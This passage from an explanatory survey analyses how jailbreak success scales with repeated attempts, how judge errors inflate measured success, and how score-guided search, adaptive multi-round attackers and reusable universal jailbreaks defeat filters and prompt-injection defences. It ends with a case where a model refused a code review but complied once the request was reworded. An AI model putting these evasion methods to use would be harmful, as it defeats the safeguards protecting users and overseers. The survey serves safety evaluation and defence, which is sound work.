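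Hughes and colleagues also did not test paraphrases, which they list as a possible improvement. Paraphrases are harder to undo than character noise but more likely to lose the original request, so their *p* could be higher or lower. The method of counting attempts still applies to them, but the 78% figure does not carry over.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Sending thousands of attempts for every request is expensive, so a tester would like to predict the result from a smaller number. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* gives poor predictions for hard requests if the tester estimates each request's *p* as the share of, say, 100 attempts that succeed. If none of the 100 succeeds, the estimate of *p* is zero and the formula predicts no success for any *N*, although the true *p* could be as high as 3% and further attempts would then probably succeed.

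The method that Feng and colleagues propose, called SABER, avoids this by treating the requests as a group. It first counts the successes for every request, then finds the values of *a* and *b* that make those counts most likely. A request with no successes simply counts as evidence that many values of *p* are small. The last step starts from the success rate already measured after *n* attempts and extends it to *N*:

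predicted ASR@*N* = 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*) × (*n* / *N*)^*a*

In the earlier example, 26.4% of requests have still not succeeded after 100 attempts. Multiplying that by (100/1,000)^0.4, or 0.398, gives 10.5% after 1,000 attempts. The predicted success rate is therefore 89.5%, compared with a true value of 89.4%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, using the same 159 HarmBench requests. They made 10,000 attempts at each request to establish the true rates, then predicted ASR@1,000 from random samples of 100 attempts. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the obvious method's by 12.04. For example, when they attacked GPT-4.1-mini with character noise, the true rate was 92.6%, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the obvious method 77.2%.

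The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 cases. When it failed, it was usually because too many requests had a *p* near zero or one. SABER's predictions were still fairly good in those cases. When they were off, they tended to underestimate the attack's success, so a company that relies on SABER should expect the real attack to do slightly better than forecast.

The fitted values also explain why one attack can overtake another. This table shows the three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, according to one of the two judges. The average *p* comes from the fitted *a* and *b*.

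| Attack | *a* | Average *p* | Measured ASR@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written string added to the request | 0.16 | 27% | 75.2% |
| Character noise | 0.37 | 15% | 92.6% |
| Rewriting by a model trained for the task | 0.99 | 20% | 99.97% |

The added string is the best attack for someone with a single attempt. By 15 attempts character noise has overtaken it, and by 1,000 the added string is well behind both of the others. It works very well on some requests and almost never on others, which is what a small *a* means, so extra attempts do little for it. (One passage of the paper states the opposite, that risk grows quickly when *a* is small, but this contradicts the paper's own formula as well as these results.)

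A ranking of attacks or defences therefore holds only for the number of attempts used to measure it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that two attacks similarly swapped ranks when the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

The third attack in the table is the closest of the three to a rephrasing attack, since it uses a language model to rewrite the request. It also has the largest *a* on this model, which means that few requests were almost impossible for it to break. It needed 223 attempts per request to break 95% of requests on GPT-4.1-mini under the other judge. The average *p* there was 15%, so the 3/*p* rule would have given an estimate of 20. The rule works for one request with a known *p*, but it greatly underestimates the attempts needed when an attacker applies it to the average *p* of a mixed set of requests.

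Both target models in this study were modest, neither had a separate filter in front of it, and nobody checked the judges' verdicts by hand. The near-100% success rate is a warning about what rewriting can do to refusal training alone, not to a system with several safeguards.

### Which curve the success rate follows

Feng and colleagues tested their predictions only up to 1,000 attempts. Predictions beyond that range depend on the shape of the curve, and researchers disagree about what shape the curve has.

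Hughes and colleagues started the discussion by noticing a regularity in their results:

−log(ASR@*N*) ≈ *c* × *N*^(−*d*)

This is a power law, which means the left-hand side shrinks by the same factor every time *N* increases tenfold. When ASR@*N* is close to 1, −log(ASR@*N*) is almost equal to the share of requests for which no attempt has yet succeeded, so the formula describes how that share declines, at a speed set by the exponent *d*. From only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers forecast the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their forecasts were too low for the models that the attack broke most often.

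Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this power law is odd. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. They found that each request in the *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* data did follow an exponential curve, but the average across requests followed a power law.

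Their explanation is that many requests have a *p* close to 0. After *N* attempts, nearly all requests with a *p* far above 1/*N* have been broken, so the remaining ones are progressively harder as *N* grows. They proved that if the density of *p* near zero is proportional to *p*^(*d* − 1), the exponential declines for individual requests add up to a power law, and the unbroken share falls as *N*^(−*d*). Under mild conditions the reverse also holds, so a power law in the average implies this kind of density near zero. The Beta distribution meets the condition with *d* = *a*, which is why its simpler formula contains *N*^(−*a*).

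The theory also explains an exception, Llama 3 8B, which failed faster than any power law predicts. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack could break every request on that model within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no nearly unbreakable requests to slow the average down.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong enough attack changes the law itself. They give the unbroken share as

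1 − ASR@*N* ≈ *C* × *N*^(−*v*) × e^(−*mN*)

The first part is the familiar power law. The factor e^(−*mN*) appears when even the safest requests have some minimum chance of producing a harmful answer, and *m* is roughly that minimum. If the minimum is 1%, the factor is 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.00005 after 1,000, by which point almost every request has produced a harmful answer at least once. If there is no minimum, *m* is zero and the power law continues to hold.

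In their experiments with a small Llama model, the attacker's failure rate on plain requests fell as a power law as the number of attempts grew. When they added text that a program had optimised to defeat the model's refusals, the failure rate fell exponentially, which is much faster. A stronger OpenAI model stayed close to the power law even under attack. On this account, an exponential decline is a sign that the attack has overwhelmed the model's safety training.

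In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the fixed exponent and the crossover to an exponential phase. In his model, log *p* follows a bell curve across requests. This leaves fewer requests at extremely small values of *p* than a Beta distribution does, so the unbroken share falls faster and faster as *N* grows. To test this, he made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two small Qwen models. On the larger one, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000, whereas a power law would have kept it constant.

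Biroli's model also makes more accurate forecasts. He fitted each method to data from 100 altered versions of each request, with 300 answers to every version, and predicted the unbroken share for up to 10,000 versions with one answer each. His own forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2. Those from the Beta method of Feng and colleagues were wrong by a factor of 1.6 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. An exponent that rises with *N* would also help to explain why earlier forecasts by both Hughes and Feng tended to be too low.

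Biroli attributes the crossover to testing too few requests. In any finite set, one request is harder than all the others. Once *N* is large enough, that request accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and the average follows that request's exponential curve. With 400 requests, of which the hardest has a *p* of 1%, the unbroken share after several hundred attempts is close to (0.99^*N*)/400. The set then appears to have a minimum *p*, but the next request added might be harder still.

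If the minimum is a property of the model under attack, the crossover should stay at the same *N* when more requests are tested, but if it is a property of the test set, the crossover should move to higher *N* as the set grows. Biroli drew random subsets of various sizes from his 400 requests and found that the crossover moved to higher *N* as the subsets grew.

This is good evidence for Biroli's explanation of his own data, but weaker evidence against Halder and colleagues. He did not repeat their experiment with optimised text, and that kind of attack could give every request a real minimum. Biroli claims only that the reported crossover is consistent with the size of the test set.

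None of this work settles the shape of the curve for rephrasing attacks. Most of Biroli's attempts added random noise to the numbers the model uses to represent each word, which requires access to the model's internals. His check with character noise gave broadly similar results, but he did not test paraphrases and limits his claims accordingly. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compares four other kinds of attack and proposes another shape, which rises quickly and then flattens towards a ceiling. It measures the attacker's computing power instead of the number of attempts, so its curve is not directly comparable with the others.

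In all the accounts, success keeps rising with *N* over the ranges tested, and a few very hard requests determine how fast. But the two newer accounts imply that a company forecasting with a fixed power law will underestimate a persistent attacker's success.

### How judge errors grow with the number of attempts

Repetition magnifies the judge's mistakes in the same way as the filter's. Suppose that a request is truly unbreakable, but that the judge wrongly flags a share *e* of the harmless answers. The chance that the experiment records the request as broken is then

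1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

With *e* = 0.001, the judge correctly labels 99.9% of harmless answers, but after 1,000 attempts per request it has marked 63% of the unbreakable requests as broken.

In an unusually good check on this, Biroli had two automatic judges score the same 4 million answers from the smaller Qwen model, then labelled 500 of the answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. An answer counted as harmful if it gave the requested content, even partially or in a degraded form.

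| Judge | Share of answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that were harmful | Requests never broken, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 4.4% | 14% | 0 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.3% | 79% | 5 |
| Both in agreement | 0.1% | 88% | 39 |

For the same set of answers, the success rate after 10,000 attempts is 100% according to the first judge and 90% if both judges have to agree. Six out of every seven answers that Granite Guardian flagged were harmless, an error rate much higher than the gap between those two figures suggests.

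Granite Guardian was least reliable on the hardest requests, where real successes are so rare that false ones outnumber them. These requests also matter most to the shape of the curve. For the 20 hardest, Biroli checked 97 answers that only Granite Guardian had flagged and found that two were harmful. It flagged about 1.4% of all answers to those requests, nearly all of them wrongly. At an error rate of 1.4% per attempt, a request that never actually succeeds has a 76% chance of being counted as a success within 100 attempts, and a 98.5% chance within 300.

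Judges also miss harmful answers. Of 96 answers that both judges deemed harmless, Biroli found three to be harmful. At that rate, the judges would have missed about four times as many harmful answers as they caught, although three cases are too few to estimate the ratio reliably. Misses usually distort ASR@*N* less than false alarms do, because the experiment continues with another attempt after a miss, whereas one false alarm permanently marks the request as broken.

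The crudest judges count any response without a refusal phrase, such as an apology, as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* describes a test that repeatedly sent unchanged requests. The success rate was 100% under a check for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and 42% in an informal review by hand. Some of the successes were real, so one refusal does not show that a model will refuse the same request next time.

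Checking the flagged answers by hand, as Hughes and colleagues did, removes false alarms but can lead to undercounting successful attacks. Their software generally stopped work on a request at the first flagged answer. If a person later overturned the flag, the request counted as unbroken even though it had not received its full 10,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues attribute an apparent levelling-off in the results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this effect. Resuming the attempts after each overturned flag would fix the problem, but takes more human time as *N* grows.

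Judge errors also matter to the dispute about the curve. A judge that flags some minimum share of harmless answers as harmful gives every request an apparent minimum *p*, which produces the same exponential crossover as a real minimum would. In Biroli's data from the smaller Qwen model, the crossover appeared after about 100 attempts when Granite Guardian judged the answers, but did not appear within 10,000 attempts when the stricter HarmBench classifier judged the same answers.

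## How a filter's answers guide the next rewording

The attempt counts so far mostly describe blind sampling, as in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, where the attacker learns nothing from failed attempts. An attacker who reads the responses can instead write several rewordings, keep the one that came closest to succeeding, reword that one, and repeat.

### Why search needs so few attempts

A simplified model shows how many attempts an attacker needs without using the filter's answers. Suppose that a filter blocks a request, that the scores of random rewordings form a bell curve around the original score, and that a rewording gets through only if it scores at least 4 standard deviations lower. Only about 1 in 31,600 rewordings scores that low, so blind sampling takes about 31,600 attempts on average. By the 3/*p* rule, a 95% chance of success takes about 95,000.

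Now suppose the attacker can see the scores. They write ten rewordings and keep the one with the lowest score, which on average is about 1.5 standard deviations below the starting point. They then write ten rewordings of that one, and so on. If the gains add up, three rounds, or 30 attempts, lower the score by about 4.6 standard deviations on average, which is enough to get past the filter. Because the gains vary by chance, about 70% of such searches would succeed within three rounds and about 97% within four.

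| Distance the score has to move, in standard deviations | Average attempts, blind sampling | Attempts when keeping the best of ten each round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 20 |
| 3 | 740 | 20 |
| 4 | 31,600 | 30 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 40 |

(The last column multiplies ten by the number of rounds whose average gains cover the distance.)

Search can collect helpful changes one at a time, whereas blind sampling has to find them all in a single rewording. Similarly, a thief opening a lock with four dials of ten digits might have to try all 10,000 combinations, but needs at most 40 tries if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit.

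### Where the simple model fails

The figure of 30 attempts is based on every round gaining as much as the first. Later rounds may gain less, because the first may remove the words that raise the score most. If each round gains half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 3.1 standard deviations, which is too little to reach the threshold. If each round gains three quarters as much, the attacker still succeeds, but needs about 40 attempts.

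The model also does not account for changes in meaning. Each round rewords the previous round's output, and choosing the lowest score favours versions that no longer contain the harmful request. An attacker who checks for this has to discard some of the lowest-scoring candidates, so each round reduces the score by less.

The score may be a poor guide for other reasons. If the service rounds its scores, many rewordings will tie. A low score from the input filter is also weak evidence of whether the model will refuse or the output filter will block the response. Finally, the estimate of 31,600 attempts for blind sampling assumes that scores follow a bell curve. If extreme scores are more common than that curve implies, blind sampling needs fewer attempts and search has less of an advantage.

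### What each kind of response is worth

An attacker who can't see a filter's decisions has to write rewordings in advance, without learning which ones work. Spammers were often in this position, because a mail filter can deliver or block a message without notifying the sender. Attackers learn more from a chatbot, because they want its answer and can see whether they got it.

The next step up is a verdict, blocked or not blocked. It tells the attacker when to stop, but it doesn't rank the failures. If all ten rewordings in a round come back blocked, the attacker has no reason to prefer any of them. In information theory, the average information in a verdict, measured in bits, is

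−*p* × log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

The average information an attacker gets from a pass-or-block verdict is highest, at one bit, when half of the attempts pass. If one attempt in 1,000 passes, it is only 0.011 bits. The attacker therefore learns little from each verdict while far from the filter's threshold and much more once close to it. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) describes this difficulty but also presents an automated attack that uses only verdicts.

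With a filter's score, the attacker can rank failed rewordings, as the search in the simple model requires. The target model's reply is less exact, but a refusal may mention what prompted it. A vague or mistaken answer also shows that the rewording no longer conveys the original request, which a filter's score can't show. The two are most useful together, with the score measuring progress and the reply confirming that the request has survived.

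Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tried to put numbers on this. They propose that

attempts needed ≈ log₂(1/*ε*) / *I*

where *ε* is the chance of failure that the attacker will tolerate and *I* is the number of bits that each response reveals about whether the attack has succeeded. Doubling *I* should halve the number of attempts.

They tested the formula on seven models with three kinds of attack, including jailbreaking. Attackers who saw only the answers' text needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw the probabilities the model gave to its words needed about 100, and those who saw its written reasoning needed a few dozen. For attacks that adapted to the responses, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to *I*. The researchers also tested plain paraphrasing, repeated until something worked. This took far more queries, and the extra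 information didn't help because the method didn't use it.

The measurements are better evidence than the theory, because the proof for a yes-or-no outcome does not establish the log₂(1/*ε*) term. Such an outcome contains at most one bit, however small *ε* is. The measured responses, though, came from the model under attack rather than a separate filter, so the figures show how much feedback can matter but not how many attempts a particular filter would withstand.

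### The early theory: verdicts alone can be enough

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked how many verdicts a spammer needs to get past a filter. Their spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and can send any other message to see the verdict. Each change to the ideal sales pitch makes it less useful to the spammer. The aim is to find a message that passes and is nearly as useful as the best one the filter would pass, which doesn't necessarily require learning how the whole filter works.

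How much a filter's answers help an attacker depends on the kind of filter. For arbitrary rules, there may be no shortcut. Suppose a filter passes only two messages and the spammer already has the less desirable one. Finding the other takes either a lucky guess or a search through an exponential number of possibilities.

Linear filters, which add up feature weights as the naive Bayes spam filters did, are much easier to evade. The spammer can start with a blocked message and change one feature at a time until it matches a message that passes. At some step the verdict must flip, which shows that the last feature changed carries weight and that the message is now close to the threshold. From there, the spammer can test other features to learn how much each one matters.

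When a feature such as a length or a price can take any value, the spammer can locate the threshold by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, so ten verdicts narrow the range about a thousandfold. Lowd and Meek proved that the spammer can get as close as they like to the lowest cost with a polynomial number of queries, one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Words are harder because a word is either in the message or not, so the spammer can't test a halfway point. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, which means no fast general solution is known. But the spammer doesn't need to know that about every word. If every change counts equally, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

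To test this in practice, they trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and attacked each filter 1,000 times with each of three word lists.

| Words the spammer could add or remove | Median queries, naive Bayes | Median queries, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

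More than half of the disguised messages needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and the worst needed 50% more. These figures exclude the 16% of attacks on naive Bayes and 28% on the maximum-entropy filter that failed because the spammer could not find a first word that changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and noted that a spammer who knew the field could manage with far fewer queries.

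*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the result to a wider family of filters, with algorithms that need only polynomially many queries, again without mapping the whole boundary. These proofs don't cover modern filters built on language models, where the effect of a word depends on the words around it. They do show that an attacker can learn enough from a filter's answers to defeat it without ever seeing a score, though this may take tens of thousands of messages.

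### The Attacker Moves Second

The fullest test of search against modern defences is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They released the paper in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. The original tests had found attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs run with little compute.

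Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, but most were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read on a user's behalf. The hidden text might tell the model to send the user's files to a stranger. The results are still relevant to rephrasing attacks because the attacker has to find a wording that gets past the safeguards. However, an injected instruction can look harmless in a way that a request for a weapon recipe can't.

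Nasr and colleagues used four families of attack, all of which repeat the cycle of proposing, scoring, selecting and updating:

- Gradient-based attacks calculate from the model's internal numbers which changes to the text should help. They need full access to the model.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that score well.
- Search keeps a pool of past attempts and has a language model write improved versions of the promising ones.
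- Human attackers do the same by judgement. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

No defence was tested against all four types of attack. Eight were tested against search and human attackers. The other four were tested against reinforcement learning, and one of those was also tested against a gradient-based attack.

Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12 defences. Three of the 12 add instructions to the model's prompt. Two of these had let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded against the third 98% of the time, and the gradient-based attack 96%. Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against two of them, and search raised the success rate against the third from 2% to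 96%.

Two more defences depend on a check that is supposed to be hidden from the attacker. The attack bypassed one every time. Against the other, MELON, search succeeded 76% of the time on one model when the attacker didn't know about the check, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew how it worked.

The remaining four defences are separate filters. This table gives the results for filters guarding two different models. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark.

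| Filter | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% |

The median covers only the successful searches, each of which had a limit of 800 attempts. (The 81% for Protect AI exceeds the 75% for no filter partly because the researchers left out some tasks when testing Protect AI.)

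Adding a filter to Gemini raised the median number of attempts from 13 to between 21 and 46, which is a small obstacle for software. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, down from 74% with no filter. Protect AI caused the same drop. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of filter, since the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a filter, and search did worse against it than against Gemini in every row.

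These attackers had more feedback than an ordinary customer gets. In the filter tests, the search program received each filter's verdict and confidence score, the model's output, and a rating from 1 to 10 by a second language model. Nasr and colleagues explain that with only a success-or-failure signal, the program could not have measured its progress and the search would have been random. The reinforcement-learning attacks used the probabilities that the target model gave to particular words, which many commercial services don't reveal. The success rates therefore apply to attackers with plentiful feedback.

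Most searches also departed from the simple model by ceasing to improve after 100 to 200 attempts, as one would expect if gains shrink. Against one of the hidden-check defences, the reinforcement-learning attacker departed from it in the opposite direction. It scored badly for a long time, found a few attempts that partly worked, and then improved very fast. Sometimes the score misled the attacker. In one test, the program learned to repeat a phrase many times, which raised its score without showing any real weakness in the defence. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

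Human contestants did better than the search software, even though they had less information about the filters. They could watch the model's reasoning and actions as it worked, but they didn't know which defences they might be facing. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the software attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the software succeeded in 69%.

The comparison favours the human contestants, because a scenario counted as broken if any of them succeeded, while the program had only one run at each. Giving the program several independent runs would probably have narrowed the gap. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios; the best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The contest is also a poor guide to how often a single human attempt succeeds. For five of six models, a larger share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard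 switched on than without it, perhaps because the prizes rewarded people for shortening attacks that already worked.

### A rewriter that reads the score

Biswas (2026) showed in *Confidently Wrong* that a much simpler search can also defeat a filter. For each of 91 prompt injections, a language model wrote four paraphrases, and Biswas kept the one that the filter scored lowest. This is one round of the search in the simple model, with four candidates instead of ten.

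Prompt-Guard-2 missed 59% of the original injections and 99% of the chosen paraphrases. Protect AI's filter missed 65% of the originals and 87% of the chosen paraphrases. Biswas did not report the miss rate for randomly chosen paraphrases, so some of these increases may have come from the paraphrasing itself rather than from the selection.

When he ran the paraphrases on a small Qwen model, the injections' success rate fell from 38.5% for the originals to 15.4% for paraphrases chosen against Prompt-Guard-2 and 19.8% for those chosen against Protect AI. Only about one injection in six both escaped the filter and worked.

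That is fewer than the attacker started with. In a larger set of unaltered injections that Biswas ran on the same Qwen model, 23% escaped Prompt-Guard-2 and worked, and 29% escaped Protect AI and worked. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ, but it suggests that rewriting every injection for the lowest score left the attacker worse off. Biswas regards his result as a lower bound, because a stronger rewriter or more rounds could do better. That is likely if the attacker also selects for paraphrases that work, but if they select only on the score, more rounds could produce more harmless text.

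### Attackers that adapt over several rounds

An attacker can also learn from replies without seeing a score. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Adversaries* with 21 scenarios in which a model does an office task, such as reviewing code or sorting support tickets, while an attacking model tries to make it break a rule. The attacker has up to 15 rounds. After each round, it sees the defending model's response and whether the attempt succeeded, but the defender remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Three models played both roles, in 945 contests. The table gives the share of contests that the attacker had won by each round.

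| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost nothing wrong with any of these models. The totals were still rising at round 15, when the researchers stopped to save on computing costs.

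More rounds would also help a blind attacker, one that cannot see its earlier attempts or the responses to them, so Jain and colleagues compared blind and sighted attackers on three of the scenarios. With the same limit of 15 attempts, the sighted attacker won 13 of 36 contests and the blind attacker won none. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, though with only 36 contests the blind attacker's true success rate could be as high as 10%. Two of the 13 wins were doubtful because the defender had approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

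Part of the advantage may have come from variety. An attacker that can't see its earlier attempts may write nearly the same thing 15 times, while one that can see them can try something new even if it learns nothing from the replies. Showing an attacker its earlier attempts but not the replies would separate the effect of variety from the effect of learning from the replies.

The attacking model's skill also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 won 17% of its contests as attacker, while Gemini won 12% and GPT-5.4 won 5%. Some of the difference may be due to refusals, since a model trained to be safe may decline to write attacks.

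The attacker also succeeded much less often when the defender could remember earlier rounds. In a separate test, with the attacker's instructions unchanged, its success rate fell from 57% against a defender with no memory to 31% against one that could see the previous attempts. The rate fell further, to 15%, when the researchers rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation. An attacker on a real service can usually keep the defender from seeing earlier attempts by starting a new conversation for each one.

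None of these scenarios included a separate filter, and an attack succeeded when the target leaked a planted secret or made a wrong decision, not when it answered a harmful question. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that replies help an attacker improve, but it doesn't measure how often the improved attempts would get past a filter.

### What a company gains by hiding the score

In the simple model, hiding the score raises the number of attempts an attacker needs from about 30 back to about 31,600. The company loses very little by hiding it, because engineers need scores to set a threshold but users don't. A blocked user may want to know the reason, and the company can give a general explanation, which helps an attacker much less than a number that changes with every edit.

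The real gain from hiding scores is probably smaller, because the verdict still gives attackers some information. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) measured this for detectors that try to tell where an image came from. Attackers who saw full scores were highly successful, but attacks still succeeded every time against two detectors the researchers had trained when those detectors gave only a yes or no. Allowing the detectors to decline to answer lowered the success rate. Images are easier to attack than text because an attacker can approach the threshold through tiny changes to pixels, whereas even the smallest change to a sentence replaces a whole character or word. The result is still evidence against relying on secrecy alone.

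Secrecy also fails if the attacker can get the same filter elsewhere. Anyone can download Prompt-Guard-2 and read its scores in private. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who buys access to Jev, a commercial filter that returns probabilities and costs $0.042 per million input tokens. At that price, scoring 10,000 short rewordings would cost well under a dollar, and the target company would see none of them.

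Access to scores doesn't guarantee success. When Li and colleagues ran an adaptive search on 50 harmful requests that each filter had blocked, it got 5 past Jev and 11 past GPT-6 Astra acting as a filter, a difference that could be due to chance. Jev's speed helped the attacker, since the search ran about eight times faster against it. Jev also wrongly flagged 27% of harmless requests, so some of its resistance may have come from blocking too much.

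A company that builds its own filter and keeps the scores private prevents this kind of practice. The attacker then has to learn from the live service, where every failed attempt leaves a record that the company can examine.

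## When one success becomes a bypass that works again

An attacker usually fails many times before getting an answer from a live service, and a single answer may not be worth that effort. The attack takes much less effort per answer if the attacker can reuse the successful text or method.

People who call a jailbreak "reliable" may mean any of four things.

| Property | What has to be true | How to measure it |
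|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same text works when the attacker resends it | Resend successful texts many times and count the harmful answers |
| Breadth | The same method works on other forbidden requests | Try the method on requests that played no part in developing it |
| Transfer | The same text or method works on other models | Take what worked on one model and send it to another unchanged |
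| Usefulness | The answers are accurate and complete enough to act on | Compare them with an unguarded model's answers, or disguise questions whose answers are known |

A jailbreak can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a text that gets the same wrong recipe every time is repeatable but useless.

### Sending the same text again

In their *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* experiments, Hughes and colleagues took altered requests that had each produced a harmful answer and sent every one of them another 100 times. Their headline figure is that a successful text worked again about 20% of the time. If each repeat has an independent 20% chance, the number of repeats needed for a 95% chance of another success is

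log 0.05 / log(1 − 0.2) = 13.4

which means 14 in practice.

The detailed results give a higher average for text, about 30%, with 25% for images and 15% for audio. The results also differ between models. The table shows the text results at temperature 1, with the number of repeats calculated in the same way.

| Target model | Share of repeats that worked | Repeats for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
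| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 19 |

The successful texts were not all equally likely to work again, although the last column is calculated as if they were. At temperature 0, a text tended to work nearly every time or hardly ever. In the extreme case, where 20% of texts always work and the rest never do, repeating one text 14 times still gives only a 20% chance of success. An attacker in that position would do better to drop a text after a few failures and look for another.

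Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness in the system and does not discover dependable patterns, but their figures suggest that the text matters too. Nearly half of the requests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet eventually answered took more than 100 attempts, so a new variation of one of those requests had a very small chance of working. If the successes had been pure luck, resending a successful text would have worked no more often than sending a new variation.

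A short calculation shows how luck and a good text can both contribute. Let *q* be the chance that a particular text works each time the attacker sends it. Texts with a high *q* are more likely to succeed and so to be among those the attacker keeps. For texts that have succeeded once,

average chance of succeeding again = average of *q*² / average of *q*

where both averages cover all the texts the attacker might have sent. Suppose that one text in 100 has a *q* of 20% and the others never work. The average of *q* is 0.2%, so the first success takes 500 attempts on average. The formula gives a repeat rate of 20%, so each later success takes only five.

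An attack that works may stop working if its wording changes slightly. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, describes research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell on attacks that imitate the style of a model's own reasoning. When the researchers rewrote the attacks in a slightly different style, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a person would read both versions as the same message.

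### From one request to many

The successful texts that Hughes and colleagues found give an attacker little help with the next request. The researchers saw no significant link between the kind of noise that worked and the subject of the request. When they showed models sets of successful and failed texts, the models could not identify what distinguished them. The method worked on most requests in the test, but it had to start again on each one.

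A reusable component that rarely works by itself can still save an attacker most of the effort. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the researchers put a long passage before each request, filled with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. The passage alone succeeded on only 6.3% of the requests. Combined with random noise, it reached a 74% success rate in 274 attempts per request, compared with about 6,000 for noise alone.

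A **universal jailbreak** is a single method that works on most forbidden requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, while a **narrow jailbreak** unlocks one specific behaviour. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes the universal kind as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information. His team, which tests leading companies' safeguards, looks for universal jailbreaks because a serious harmful project takes many exchanges with the model, and a trick that works on only one question will not be enough to complete it.

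Researchers have to choose how many requests count as "most". Cunningham and colleagues required success on more than five of eight questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) met a stricter standard with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the institute's jailbreak took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

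UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* presents an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so people do not have to find them by hand.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took two of Anthropic's models offline. The company had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. At the same time, it gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

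The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon. Willison quotes Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, who read the report. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but when the researchers reworded the request by hand and asked it to fix the code, it agreed. Through several manual steps, they then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

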